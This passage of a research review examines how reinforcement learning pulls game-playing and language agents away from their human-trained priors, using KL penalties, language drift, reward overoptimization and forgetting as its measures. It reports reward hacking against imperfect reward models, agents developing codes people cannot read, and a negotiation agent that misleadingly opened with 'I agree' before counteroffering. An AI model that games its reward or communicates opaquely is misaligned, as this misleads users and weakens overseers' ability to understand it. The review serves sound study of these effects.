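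They attribute this to RL erasing skills the agent needs later in the game while improving the ones it needs earlier. The probability of an action can change even if it never appears in a rollout, because the same weights control everything the agent does. An update that makes the agent better at chopping trees may also change what it would do at a furnace. Since the agent hasn't reached a furnace yet, no reward corrects the damage. By the time it has the materials to smelt iron, it may have lost what it learned about smelting from human players.

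Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) find in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* that this kind of loss is common. Their models got worse at parts of a game that pretraining had taught them to play well but that they did not visit early in RL. In the dungeon game NetHack, standard methods for preserving old knowledge raised the best score for a neural network from 5,000 points to over 10,000.

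Baker and colleagues added this term to the quantity that training minimizes:

$$L = \rho\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{pretrained}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

Here π_θ is the policy in training, the pretrained policy stays frozen, and ρ sets the strength of the penalty. With the pretrained policy first, the divergence is especially sensitive to the loss of rare human behaviors. Suppose the pretrained agent uses a furnace 1% of the times it could, and RL cuts this to 0.001%. The divergence is 0.059 nats in this order but only 0.010 nats in the other. The penalty also replaced a common bonus for random exploration, so that when rewards gave the agent no reason to prefer one action over another, it would act like a person rather than at random.

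A strong penalty kept the agent from pursuing reward properly, while a weak one did not protect its skills. The researchers therefore started the penalty coefficient ρ at 0.2 and multiplied it by 0.9995 after each of about 4,000 iterations, ending at 0.027. This tied the agent most strongly to human play early in training, when most of the useful skills had not yet earned any reward.

Progress stalled about 7% of the way through RL. If the GPUs used for pretraining and RL were comparable, RL had by then used only about 2% of the combined compute, not counting the processors that ran the game. This estimate starts from the largest pretrained network, which took nine days on 720 GPUs. The network used for RL had half as many parameters and made half as many passes through the data, so pretraining it probably took about 1,600 GPU-days. A full RL run took 480 GPU-days.

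This evidence is weaker than it looks from the scores. Each result comes from a single run, and the run without a penalty used about one-seventh the learning rate, because at the normal rate the agent didn't learn to collect logs. Baker and colleagues suspect that the penalty also prevented overly large updates, so some of its benefit may have come from steadier training. They inferred the loss of skills from the agent's stalled progress. A more direct test would give the agent the materials for a pickaxe at several points during RL and count how often it made one.

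If their explanation is right, RL can destroy part of a prior without replacing it with anything better. When the Minecraft agent lost human skills, it got stuck rather than becoming more like AlphaZero. A large departure from the starting model therefore does not by itself show that reward has become the main influence on behavior.

### Diplomacy: conventions that self-play cannot guess

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of a map of Europe. They move at the same time, and each has to cooperate with some rivals against others. One unit can support another's attack, but only if its order matches that attack exactly. In the no-press version, players can't talk, so they depend on shared habits to coordinate.

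In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA from random weights. On each turn, DORA considers a set of possible orders for every player and searches for an approximate equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing strategy alone. Training then moves its networks toward the results of that search, much as in AlphaGo Zero. DORA beat top human players in a two-player version of Diplomacy, with an average score of 78% after a correction for luck.

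The result was different in the seven-player game, where Bakhtin and colleagues placed one copy of DORA among six copies of SearchBot, an earlier agent that searches with networks trained on human games. Players of equal strength would score 14.3% each. DORA scored 11.0%, but a single SearchBot among six DORAs scored only 1.1%. Each agent did badly when surrounded by the other kind, so DORA's below-average score doesn't show that it was simply weaker.

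Two DORA agents trained with different random seeds were also incompatible. One scored 7.5% against six copies of the other, which scored 3.2% when the roles were reversed. By contrast, the two AlphaZero runs that McGrath and colleagues compared developed similar concepts in chess, where a good move doesn't depend on sharing a convention with the opponent.

A simple model shows why the prior matters so much here. Suppose two allies can capture a province if one attacks and the other supports, and it makes no difference which does which. By one convention, the northern unit attacks, and by the other, the southern unit does. If a share p of players follow the northern convention, it succeeds with probability p and the southern one with probability 1−p. In self-play, the average policy gradient on the network's raw score for the northern convention is proportional to

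$$p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

This is positive when p is above one half and negative when it is below. An agent that starts with the northern convention 60% of the time will move toward always using it, while one that starts at 40% will abandon it. Both end up with the same reward, and more RL only strengthens the initial preference. An agent with random weights starts near 50%, so which convention it learns depends on chance.

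Real agents that started from human play did not retain human conventions this well. Bakhtin and colleagues trained some of these agents for different lengths of time, without a KL penalty, and tested each against six SearchBots. In one version, a network trained on human games proposed the search's candidate orders throughout training, while in the other the proposals changed as the agent learned.

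| Training updates | Fixed human proposals | Changing proposals |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 36.3% | Not reported |
| 100,000 | 34.3% | 20.5% |
| 300,000 | 28.4% | 18.6% |

All of these agents did better than DORA, so the human start still mattered after 300,000 updates. But their scores against human-like opponents fell as self-play continued, and fell to lower levels when the proposals could change. Limiting the search to orders that people might choose also tied the agents to human play.

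Unequal payoffs may explain part of the decline. In the simple model, suppose the southern convention gives players who share it 1.5 points instead of 1. If 55% of players follow the northern convention, an agent earns 0.55 points on average by following it and 0.675 by following the southern one, so RL will switch the agent to the southern one. All the opponents in self-play can make the same switch, so training doesn't penalize the agent for becoming harder for people to work with.

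The fixed-proposal agent's rate of agreement with people can also be compared with that of an agent trained from scratch, a comparison that was missing for AlphaGo Master. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reports how often these agents predicted the orders that people gave. DORA, the agent trained from scratch, was right 29.1% of the time, and the fixed-proposal agent 37.8%. The 8.7-percentage-point difference probably comes from human data, though it could reflect the fixed proposals as well as the initial weights.

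### Choosing the weight on human play

Jacob and colleagues developed a method called piKL that lets designers choose how closely an agent follows human play. The agent maximizes

$$U(\pi) = u(\pi) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \tau)$$

where u is the expected reward, given what the other players do, and τ is a policy trained to imitate people. The weight λ is the price of departing from τ, in units of reward per nat. If the other players' strategies stay fixed, the best policy is

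$$\pi(a) \propto \tau(a)\, e^{u(a)/\lambda}$$

For example, suppose people choose order A 90% of the time and order B 10% of the time, and B is worth 0.02 more on a scale from 0 to 1. With λ at 0.1, the agent chooses B about 12% of the time. With λ at 0.001, it chooses B almost always. If A and B are worth exactly the same, it chooses B 10% of the time at either setting. Even a weak penalty preserves how often people choose each of several equally good conventions, because the reward doesn't favor any of them.

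In no-press Diplomacy, piKL with λ at 0.1 predicted human orders about as accurately as the imitation policy and scored 1.4 times as much when playing against six copies of that policy. With λ at 0.001, it beat searches without a penalty by about 5% in score and about 6% in predicting human orders. Jacob and colleagues entered the λ = 0.001 agent in games with a mixed pool of eight agents, some more human-like than others. It had the best average score, 32.9%, but a similar agent without the penalty scored 31.3%. Each figure has a standard error of 0.7 points, so the difference may be chance.

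An agent that departs somewhat from an imitation policy can match human play more closely than the policy itself does. In Go, Jacob and colleagues' imitation network predicted 57.8% of professional moves. Searching ahead with a moderate pull toward that network raised the figure to 58.5%, while a weaker pull lowered it to 57.1%. People plan ahead, and an imitation network captures this imperfectly. An agent with a small KL divergence from a pretrained model may therefore have kept some of the model's mistakes about human behavior.

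These experiments applied the penalty while the agent was choosing moves, not during RL. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) extends the method to self-play training. The agent starts with networks trained on human games, and the human policy in the penalty stays fixed throughout. The penalty's weight, λ, varies between decisions but always comes from the same distribution. Moves are more human-like when λ is high and chosen more for reward when it is low, so the agent gets practice in the situations that both kinds of move lead to.

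### Why more RL need not remove the prior

A fixed penalty limits how far the best policy can be from human play, however long training lasts. The imitation policy has no penalty, while a policy D nats away has a penalty of λD, so moving there is worthwhile only if it raises the reward by at least λD. If rewards range from 0 to 1, the best policy is therefore at most 1/λ nats from the imitation policy. This limit is 10 nats when λ is 0.1 but 1,000 nats when λ is 0.001, which is too loose to guarantee much. Jacob and colleagues prove a similar limit for piKL as the number of search iterations grows.

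We therefore can't tell from the amount of RL alone whether a prior survives. AlphaStar kept its penalty through a run in which RL probably took more than 90% of the compute, and it still seemed to play in some human ways. The Minecraft agent without a penalty appears to have lost useful human skills when RL took only about 2% of the compute. The games and the evidence differ too much for a precise comparison, but a threshold based only on compute share or optimization steps would be hard to reconcile with both results.

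AlphaStar is not evidence that language models will stay anchored through equally heavy RL. Many recent reasoning models train without a KL penalty, so if they stay close to human text, something else must be keeping them there.

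## Negotiation and translation agents whose language drifted

Reinforcement learning can move a model away from ordinary English, and researchers saw this years before large reasoning models existed. Between 2017 and 2020, several groups trained small networks to imitate human sentences, then rewarded them for completing a task by exchanging messages with another network, regardless of how the messages were worded. In the simplest versions of these experiments, the networks got better at the task while their English deteriorated, which researchers call language drift.

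### Bargaining over books, hats and balls

The best-known case is Facebook's *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), in which two agents bargain in English over five to seven objects, a mix of books, hats and balls. Each agent has its own secret values for the objects, which add up to 10 points. The agents exchange messages until one signals a deal, and then each states separately who gets what. If their statements conflict, both score zero.

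The researchers collected 5,808 negotiations between people and trained a network to predict the dialogue word by word. This imitation agent wrote fluent English but gave in too easily. They then had it negotiate against a copy of itself and trained it with a policy gradient, using the negotiation score as the reward.

When the researchers updated both agents, the language diverged from English. The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) reproduces an exchange in which an agent repeats variations on "balls have zero to me to me to me". Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, said in an interview quoted by the fact-checking site Snopes that the agents got no reward for sticking to English. For example, he said, an agent might repeat "the" five times to ask for five copies of an item.

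Lewis and colleagues used two remedies. They updated only one agent and froze its partner, which could process only the English it had learned from human dialogues, so a private code would usually have lost the agent points. After every four RL updates, they also trained the agent for one update to imitate the human dialogues.

With both remedies, a run of 4,086 simulated conversations changed the language only a little. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, rose from 5.47 to 5.86 on human messages, an increase in loss of about 0.07 nats per token. The agent's average score rose from 5.4 to 7.1 against the imitation agent but fell from 4.7 to 4.3 against people, because fewer of those negotiations ended in a deal.

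The agent's fluent sentences could also mislead. When the researchers combined RL with a method for planning ahead, the agent sometimes began a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counteroffer, which frustrated its human partners. Lewis and colleagues suggest that it had learned from human dialogues that messages beginning this way usually came at the end, and that partners rarely kept bargaining after them.

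Mike Lewis's team at Facebook stopped some experiments because it wanted agents that could talk to people, and then changed the training. In the summer of 2017, news outlets wrongly reported that Facebook had hurriedly shut the agents down because they had invented a language. "There was no panic, and the project hasn't been shut down," Lewis told Snopes. Facebook had already described the divergence and the frozen partner in its June announcement, weeks before the headlines. The Register also denied the shutdown but blamed the divergence on a software bug, whereas Lewis and Batra both attribute it to the reward.

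### Successful translation through broken English

Lewis and colleagues gave no measurements for the agents that drifted. Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, designed a game that made drift easy to measure. One network translates a French sentence into English, and a second translates that English into German. The researchers pretrained the networks separately on translated TED talks, then trained them together on captions for 30,000 photographs. They used human-written English captions only to measure drift.

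For each caption, the first network's reward was

$$R = \log p_B(\text{German} \mid \text{English message})$$

where p_B is the probability that the second network gives to the correct German caption. The second network learned by ordinary supervised training on the German. Both could therefore adapt to each other, and neither had any reason to keep the message in good English.

The table shows BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

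| Training on the captions | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Second network only | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both networks | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Both, with a reward for fluent English | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Both, with rewards for fluency and for matching the photograph | 23.65 | 27.87 |

Training both networks raised the German score by 8.2 points, but 6.1 of those points could be gained without changing the English. Letting the English change added only about two more points to the German score and lowered the English score by nearly 15.

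In one pair of networks, "punk" came to mean "child". The first network translated a French caption about a child sitting on a rock as "a punk sitting sitting on on a broken", and the second translated that into a correct German sentence with the original meaning. The first network used "punk" in 15 of the 35 captions where the human English version had "child", although nothing in the training data connected the two words.

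Lee and colleagues first tried to prevent drift by also rewarding messages for their log-probability under a separate English language model. This made the messages more fluent but not much more accurate. On a test set of talks, the first network's recall of words like "the" and "a" rose from 57% to 72%, but its recall of nouns rose only from 38% to 39% and its recall of adjectives fell from 32% to 21%. The researchers point out that a message can be good English without conveying the intended meaning, as when "democracy is a political system" is used to say that there are two elephants and a lion.

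They then added visual grounding, which rewarded messages that a separate model could match to the right photograph. Recall rose to 43% for nouns and 33% for adjectives, and they no longer found swaps like "punk" for "child". Grounding without the fluency reward left the English score at 14.20, so the agents needed both rewards.

The German score also improved with each addition, so drift was not necessary for doing well in this game. The agents that had to stay near English arrived at a better code for the task than the agents that could use any code.

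Some of the drift might have come from an entropy bonus. To encourage exploration, Lee and colleagues rewarded the first network for spreading its probability over more words. But Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, repeated the game with a different training method that optimized only the translation task. The German score rose by 11.3 points and the English score fell by 10.2, so the bonus can't explain all of the drift.

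### Drift in form, meaning and use

*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) distinguishes three kinds of language drift. In its game, a speaker sees two cartoon scenes and describes one of them, and a listener picks the scene that was described. The speaker starts as a captioning model trained on human descriptions. It then learns by RL, with a reward whenever the listener picks correctly, while the listener learns alongside it.

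In structural drift, sentences stop being fluent or grammatical. One speaker trained without a KL penalty produced "it is camping camping" and kept repeating the word. Semantic drift is a change in meaning. For example, another speaker used "tree" for the ground and wrote "the tent is in the tree".

Pragmatic drift is a change in how language is used, so that the listener takes a message to mean something a person would not. One speaker wrote "Mike has a hat", which was true of both scenes. A person could only guess which one it described, but the trained listener chose correctly. The message had apparently taken on an extra meaning for the pair, perhaps that the hat was yellow or that the picture was darker.

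A fluency score is the log-probability of a message m under a general language model, log p(m). It detects drift in form well, but it ignores the scene, so it detects drift in meaning only when the wrong word also makes the sentence unusual. A speaker that consistently swapped "left" and "right" would score about the same as before. Detecting the swap requires a score such as log p(m|i), the log-probability of the message given the image i. Even that score misses drift in use, which depends on how the listener interprets a true sentence. Lazaridou and colleagues estimate this drift by comparing the trained listener's success with that of people.

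| Speaker | Fluency, log p(m) | Success with trained listener | Success with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captioning model before RL | −8.63 | 77% | 78% |
| After RL, no KL penalty | −442.00 | 82% | 62% |
| After RL, with KL penalty | −11.75 | 79% | 69% |
| Frozen captioning model, with RL choosing among its sentences | −10.18 | 92% | 81% |
| Trained from scratch | Not reported | 98% | 50% |

The KL penalty prevented most of the damage to fluency, but people still understood the speaker less well than they had before RL. The speaker trained without the penalty scored very poorly on fluency but kept some connection to English, since people did better than chance with its messages. They did no better than chance with messages from the speaker trained from scratch.

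In a further test, Lazaridou and colleagues let the speaker choose only among captions that people had written for the correct scene, so every message was fluent and true. When RL updated only the part that chose the caption, the trained listener succeeded 88% of the time and human listeners 92%. When RL also updated both agents' vision networks, the trained listener's success rose to 96% and human listeners' fell to 88%. The fall is small, but nobody could have explained from scores of the sentences alone why the trained listener now did better than people.

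RL can also change how a model uses words while adding little KL divergence. Suppose the starting model gives each of five true captions equally often, and RL teaches it to pick one according to a private code. The divergence from the trained model to the starting model is at most ln 5, or about 1.6 nats per message, however elaborate the code is. People may therefore misinterpret a model's words even when the KL divergence is small.

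### Keeping the language human

Early remedies gave the agents a reason to stay understandable or limited what RL could change. Lazaridou and colleagues tried the first approach by freezing the listener while they retrained their KL-penalized speaker. The speaker's success with people rose from 69% to 75%, still slightly below the original captioning model. Their best speaker, which reached 86% with people, left the captioning model's weights unchanged and used RL only to choose among 20 of its sentences, with a built-in estimate of how a listener would respond.

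Lu and colleagues found that when they mixed imitation with RL in the translation game, as the Facebook team had done in its own work, a light weight on imitation let the English drift, while a heavy weight preserved the English but limited improvement in the German. Their alternative, seeded iterated learning, briefly trains a copy of the model on the task. The original then imitates the copy's messages for a limited number of steps, so it tends to learn the regular parts of the copy's language and miss its newer quirks. Repeating this cycle raised the German score by 12.6 points without lowering the English score.

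*Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, the group's follow-up the same year, reported that mixed training could collapse late in a run and that seeded iterated learning made models worse at predicting human text. It proposed combining the two methods.

### How little RL it took

The agents' language drifted after very little RL. Lewis told Snopes that the drift appeared after thousands of conversations between the agents. In the imitation stage, the network had trained on more than 5,000 human dialogues, each from both sides, 30 times over, or roughly 300,000 examples. If the runs that drifted were about as long as the published one, which had 4,086 conversations, RL processed around 1% as many examples. The rewards in a run of that length would have carried less than 2 kilobytes of information, since a whole-number score from 0 to 10 carries at most 3.5 bits.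 AlphaStar, which was trained with a KL penalty, seemed to keep some human habits through much more RL.

Lu and colleagues tested the effect of one remedy, seeded iterated learning, more directly by stopping it after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps and continuing with ordinary training on the task. In each case, the English score began to drop sharply as soon as the remedy stopped, while the task score kept rising. Tens of thousands of steps with the remedy had kept the language intact without making it more stable. The number of optimization steps is therefore a poor guide to drift unless we also know what else the training rewarded or penalized.

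These numbers don't transfer directly to modern language models. The translation networks had a single layer of 256 units and had learned English from a collection of talks, so their prior was probably much easier to disturb. The kind of task may also matter. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, trained three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics, rewarding only the final answer. In the two models that had to learn new behavior, RL made the reasoning harder for other models to follow than supervised training did. This didn't happen in the third model, which could already solve many of the problems.

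Large reasoning models have since shown similar-looking changes, including DeepSeek-R1-Zero's mixing of languages and odd wording in some recent models' reasoning. They usually have no second agent to develop a code with, but they read their own earlier text as they work toward an answer. Because the same network is both writer and reader, RL updates both at once, much as it did when Facebook's negotiators drifted. Ordinary training can't freeze the reader, so any pressure to stay understandable has to come from the reward, a penalty or the pretrained prior.

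## Reward overoptimization and forgetting: distance measured in KL

A penalty on KL divergence kept AlphaStar near human play and preserved most of the fluency of agents that described pictures. Chatbot developers have used the same penalty, and KL divergence has become a common way to report how far a training run has moved a language model. Researchers have tried to use this distance to predict overoptimization, in which a model earns more of an imperfect reward while its answers get worse, and forgetting, in which a model loses abilities that the training was not about. If either began at a predictable distance, that might be the point where anchoring ends.

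### The best policy under a KL penalty

In RL from human feedback, developers train a reward model to predict which of two answers people will prefer, then train the language model to score well on it. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, analyze the usual objective:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}[r(x)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

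This has the same form as the piKL objective for Diplomacy, with the starting model π₀ in place of the human policy, r(x) as the reward for answer x and β as the weight on the penalty. Writing out the divergence and collecting terms gives

$$J(\pi) = -\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z, \qquad \pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_0(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

The constant Z makes the probabilities add up to one and doesn't depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the best policy is π*. It multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results.

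As Korbak and colleagues point out, this is Bayes' rule. The starting model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence about which answers are good, and π* is the posterior. A smaller β makes the evidence stronger. With a right-or-wrong reward, the best policy has e^(1/β) times the starting model's odds of success, which is about 22,000 times when β is 0.1. A model that succeeds 1% of the time would end up at 99.6%, but one that succeeds once in a million attempts would reach only 2.2%, however long it trained. With β at 0.05, the second model would reach 99.8%.

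The best policy keeps answers that earn the same reward in their starting proportions to one another, as with equally good conventions in Diplomacy. Behavior that doesn't affect reward therefore stays anchored at any β above zero.

Without a KL penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the answers with the highest reward. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse. They argue that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, because the objective doesn't reward variety. Collapse should be less of a problem with verifiable rewards, because a vast number of differently worded answers can all get the top score. This may partly explain why recent reasoning models can train without a penalty.

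These results describe the best possible policy, which a real run may never reach. Many trainers stop a run once the KL divergence reaches some limit. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) says the Bayesian result probably does not strictly hold in that case, but it treats such results as only a rough guide to practice anyway.

### The price of success in nats

Suppose a model must always succeed at a task while staying as close as possible to the starting model. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, prove that the closest such policy is the starting model conditioned on success, which is what one would get by sampling from it repeatedly and discarding the failures. If the starting model succeeds with probability p, every successful answer becomes 1/p times as likely, so the divergence from the trained model to the starting model is

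$$\sum_{x\ \text{succeeds}} \frac{\pi_0(x)}{p} \log \frac{1}{p} = -\ln p$$

This is 4.6 nats for a behavior that starts at 1 in 100 and 13.8 nats for one that starts at 1 in a million. So RL can, in principle, make an extremely rare behavior universal at a modest distance from the starting model.

Small changes in wording can produce a much larger KL divergence. The divergences of successive tokens add up, so an average of 0.01 nats per token comes to 100 nats over an answer of 10,000 tokens. Phrasing alone could account for that total. If the starting model chose evenly between two interchangeable wordings, and RL made it always choose the same one, each such choice would add ln 2, or 0.69 nats, and one every 70 tokens would add up to about 100. A large total therefore doesn't show that a model has learned anything remote from its prior. The 13.8 nats for the one-in-a-million behavior would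 average only 0.0014 nats per token over an answer of the same length, so a tiny per-token figure doesn't rule out that a model has learned such a behavior.

Shenfeld and colleagues go further and argue that, even without a KL penalty, policy gradients lead to the successful policy closest in KL to the starting model. If so, RL would preserve the mix of styles among successful answers, and reward-neutral behavior would stay anchored however long training lasted. But their proof assumes that each update fits the model almost perfectly to its current successes. It also assumes that the policies a network can represent form a convenient mathematical family, which they acknowledge is generally not true of neural networks.

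A small example shows how ordinary gradient steps can depart from this result. Suppose a model answers wrongly 90% of the time, correctly in a formal style 8% of the time and correctly in a casual style 2% of the time, with a separate logit for each kind of answer. The average policy gradient raises each correct style's logit in proportion to that style's current probability, so the formal style's logit rises four times as fast at first, and its lead grows. By the time the success rate reaches 99%, the casual style has fallen from 20% of correct answers to about 1%, although the reward never penalized it. The KL divergence from the trained model to the starting one is then 2.40 nats, only 0.18 more than for the closest policy with the same success rate.

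### Overoptimization

A reward model imitates human judgment imperfectly, so RL can favor answers that the reward model overrates. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how the damage grows with KL divergence. They used language models from the GPT-3 series, which are long out of date.

Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and called its score the gold reward. They labeled 100,000 pairs of answers with this model and trained proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold reward.

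They did this in two ways. One was RL, in most experiments without an explicit KL penalty. The other was best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers from the starting model and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. Best-of-n changes no weights, but it does change which answers come out, and its divergence from the starting model follows directly from n:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

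That gives 1.8 nats for n = 16, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000.

With both methods, the gold reward rose at first and later fell, while the proxy reward kept climbing. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that these curves fit the gold reward well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. The curve peaks at d = a/2b for best-of-n and at d = e^(a/b − 1) for RL. If the curves continued to hold, best-of-n would lose all its gains at four times the KL divergence of its peak, and RL at about 7.4 times. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using values of n up to 1,000, then successfully predicted the results up to 60,000. They note that the RL curve probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

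*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same RL curve to methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The paper used GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold reward, and the RL curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL divergence.

RL needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to raise the gold reward and to lower it. Without a KL penalty, RL's divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of optimization steps, whereas best-of-n's grows only with the logarithm of n. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence is unsuitable for comparing the amount of optimization across methods. A policy can diverge through changes that don't affect the reward, and a small, targeted change can alter behavior substantially.

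In their experiments, an explicit KL penalty raised the proxy reward reached at a given KL divergence but not the gold reward, so its effect on gold reward was like that of stopping early. They caution that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

### What the peak shows

Gao and colleagues' results suggest that the KL divergence at which gold reward peaks mostly reflects the quality of the reward model, rather than the distance at which the starting model stops keeping behavior sensible. When they varied only the size of the proxy, b changed while a stayed roughly constant for RL, which moves the peak. When they kept the proxy the same and used a language model with 6 billion parameters rather than 1.2 billion, gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

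Best-of-n gives another reason to separate the two ideas. Every answer comes from the starting model with its weights unchanged, so the model is fully anchored by the novelty test. But its gold reward also falls eventually as n grows, because a faulty reward model picks the answers.

With an exact reward, performance would not peak and then fall as optimization continues. For example, if a program checks proofs without error, RL should be able to keep improving a model's success at proving theorems even if the model's writing becomes unrecognizable. The lack of overoptimization in a run with verifiable rewards is therefore not evidence that pretraining still anchors the model's behavior.

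Distance from the starting model probably still matters somewhat. The proxies were trained on answers that the language model wrote before it was optimized against them, so they were presumably most accurate on similar answers. The peak may be roughly where the answers stop resembling that training data. Human habits could disappear well before or after the peak, and finding out would require measuring behavior that doesn't affect the reward, such as tone, on both sides of it.

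### Extreme reward at a small distance

How much reward a given KL divergence can buy depends on how the rewards of the starting model's answers are distributed. If they follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, multiplying the probabilities by exp(r/β) shifts the whole bell curve without changing its shape. The largest possible gain at divergence D is then

$$\Delta r = \sigma \sqrt{2D}$$

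This matches the observation, which Korbak and colleagues left unexplained, that reward in RL from human feedback rises roughly in proportion to the square root of KL divergence. It also means that small divergences permit only small gains. For example, a divergence of 0.02 nats allows a gain of at most 0.2 standard deviations.

Normally distributed errors in the proxy reward would not by themselves make the true reward fall. Suppose the proxy reward is the true reward plus independent noise, and the true reward and the noise are both normal with the same variance. Then, on average, the true reward rises by half of any gain in proxy reward. Gao and colleagues infer from the fall in gold reward that the errors must have a different distribution or a different source.

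Kwa and colleagues showed in 2024 that some policies can earn arbitrarily high average reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting model, while providing no more real benefit than that model. This can happen when the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are more common than under any exponential distribution.

Suppose, for example, that the probability of an answer's reward exceeding t is 1/t² for any t above 1, so the average reward is 2. A policy behaves like the starting model 99.9% of the time and otherwise gives only answers with a reward above a million. Its average reward is about 2,000, but its divergence from the starting model is only 0.02 nats, because the high-reward answers have a large log-ratio but make up a thousandth of the policy's answers. If those high rewards are errors, the policy is no more useful than the starting model.

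The result assumes that the errors are independent of true quality and have a heavier tail than true quality. If the errors are independent and light-tailed, loosening the penalty can instead raise true quality without limit. Kwa and colleagues also examined existing reward models, whose tails looked light.

The theorem shows what a small KL divergence permits, but RL may not find it. In the example, the starting model gives an answer with a reward above a million about once in a trillion attempts, so policy-gradient training would almost certainly never sample one. Right-or-wrong rewards can't have a heavy tail, because they never exceed 1. With such a reward, a KL divergence of 0.02 nats per answer can raise the success rate by at most about 10 percentage points.

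The example also shows why average reward is a poor measure of how much a model has changed. The policy's average reward rose a thousandfold, but 999 in 1,000 of its answers are what the starting model would have given.

### KL divergence as a predictor of forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues compared how much language models forget during RL and during supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small post-trained model, separately on mathematics, science questions and tool use. The RL runs used a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty. They trained dozens of models with different settings and tested each on six benchmarks unrelated to the training tasks. RL improved performance on the new task while leaving the benchmark scores nearly unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning achieved similar improvements only with a drop in the benchmark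 scores.

To find out why, they designed a much smaller experiment that they could repeat hundreds of times. They first trained a simple network to classify pictures of clothing and to recognize whether a handwritten digit was even or odd. For an even digit, any even label counted as correct, so the network could succeed in many ways. The researchers then trained the network further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing.

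On the digit pictures, a quadratic curve in the KL divergence from the starting model to the trained one explained 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). Using the divergence in the opposite direction gave an R² of 0.93, and using measures of how much the weights had changed gave 0.58 or less. The fit was weaker in the language models, with an R² of 0.71.

A further test suggests that the training algorithm matters only through the distribution it produces. Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which correct labels would keep the network closest to its starting point, then used them for supervised training. The network forgot even less than it did with RL. RL usually keeps a model close to its starting point because it trains on the model's own answers, while supervised fine-tuning can pull a model toward answers it would rarely give.

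The divergence of −ln p is measured from the trained model to the starting one, but the best predictor of forgetting is the divergence from the starting model to the trained one, which is also the direction used for the penalty in Minecraft. Suppose RL raises a success rate from 1% to 99%. The divergence is then 4.50 nats in both directions. If RL continues until the success rate is 99.99%, the divergence from the trained model to the starting one rises only to 4.60 nats, while the divergence from the starting model to the trained one rises to 9.06. The latter has no upper limit, since it becomes infinite if the trained model never gives an answer that the starting model sometimes gave.

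### Conflicting evidence

Later studies also find that RL causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, but they differ on how well KL divergence predicts the amount. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) trained Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or an arithmetic game called Countdown. RL raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on Countdown by 60 percentage points and slightly improved its average on other tasks. Supervised fine-tuning raised its Countdown accuracy by 26 points and lowered its average on other tasks by 36. Removing the KL penalty from RL made little difference in most cases, so the penalty was not the main reason that RL caused little forgetting.

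Chen and colleagues measured KL divergence from the starting model to the trained one, the direction Shenfeld and colleagues recommend. Across all the models, methods and tasks for which they report this divergence, its correlation with forgetting was only 0.52. In a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, RL on Countdown produced a divergence of 34.9 and lowered scores on other tasks by 0.9 points. Fine-tuning the same model on its own correct answers to general-knowledge questions produced a divergence of only 3.0 but lowered scores on other tasks by 14 points.

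Much of this disagreement may come from combining tasks whose divergences are on very different scales. The supervised runs on Countdown had divergences of 800 to 1,250, while those on general knowledge had 3 to 48. Within each task, the correlations calculated from the published figures are 0.75 for instruction following and 0.90 for both other tasks, with six trained models per task. A KL threshold measured on one task would therefore not carry over to another, even if KL divergence predicted forgetting well within each.

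Those higher correlations mainly reflect the difference between RL, which had low divergence and little forgetting, and supervised fine-tuning, which had more of both. Chen and colleagues also compared fine-tuning on a larger model's answers with fine-tuning on the starting model's own correct answers. In four of the six combinations of model and task, the method with the higher KL divergence caused less forgetting.

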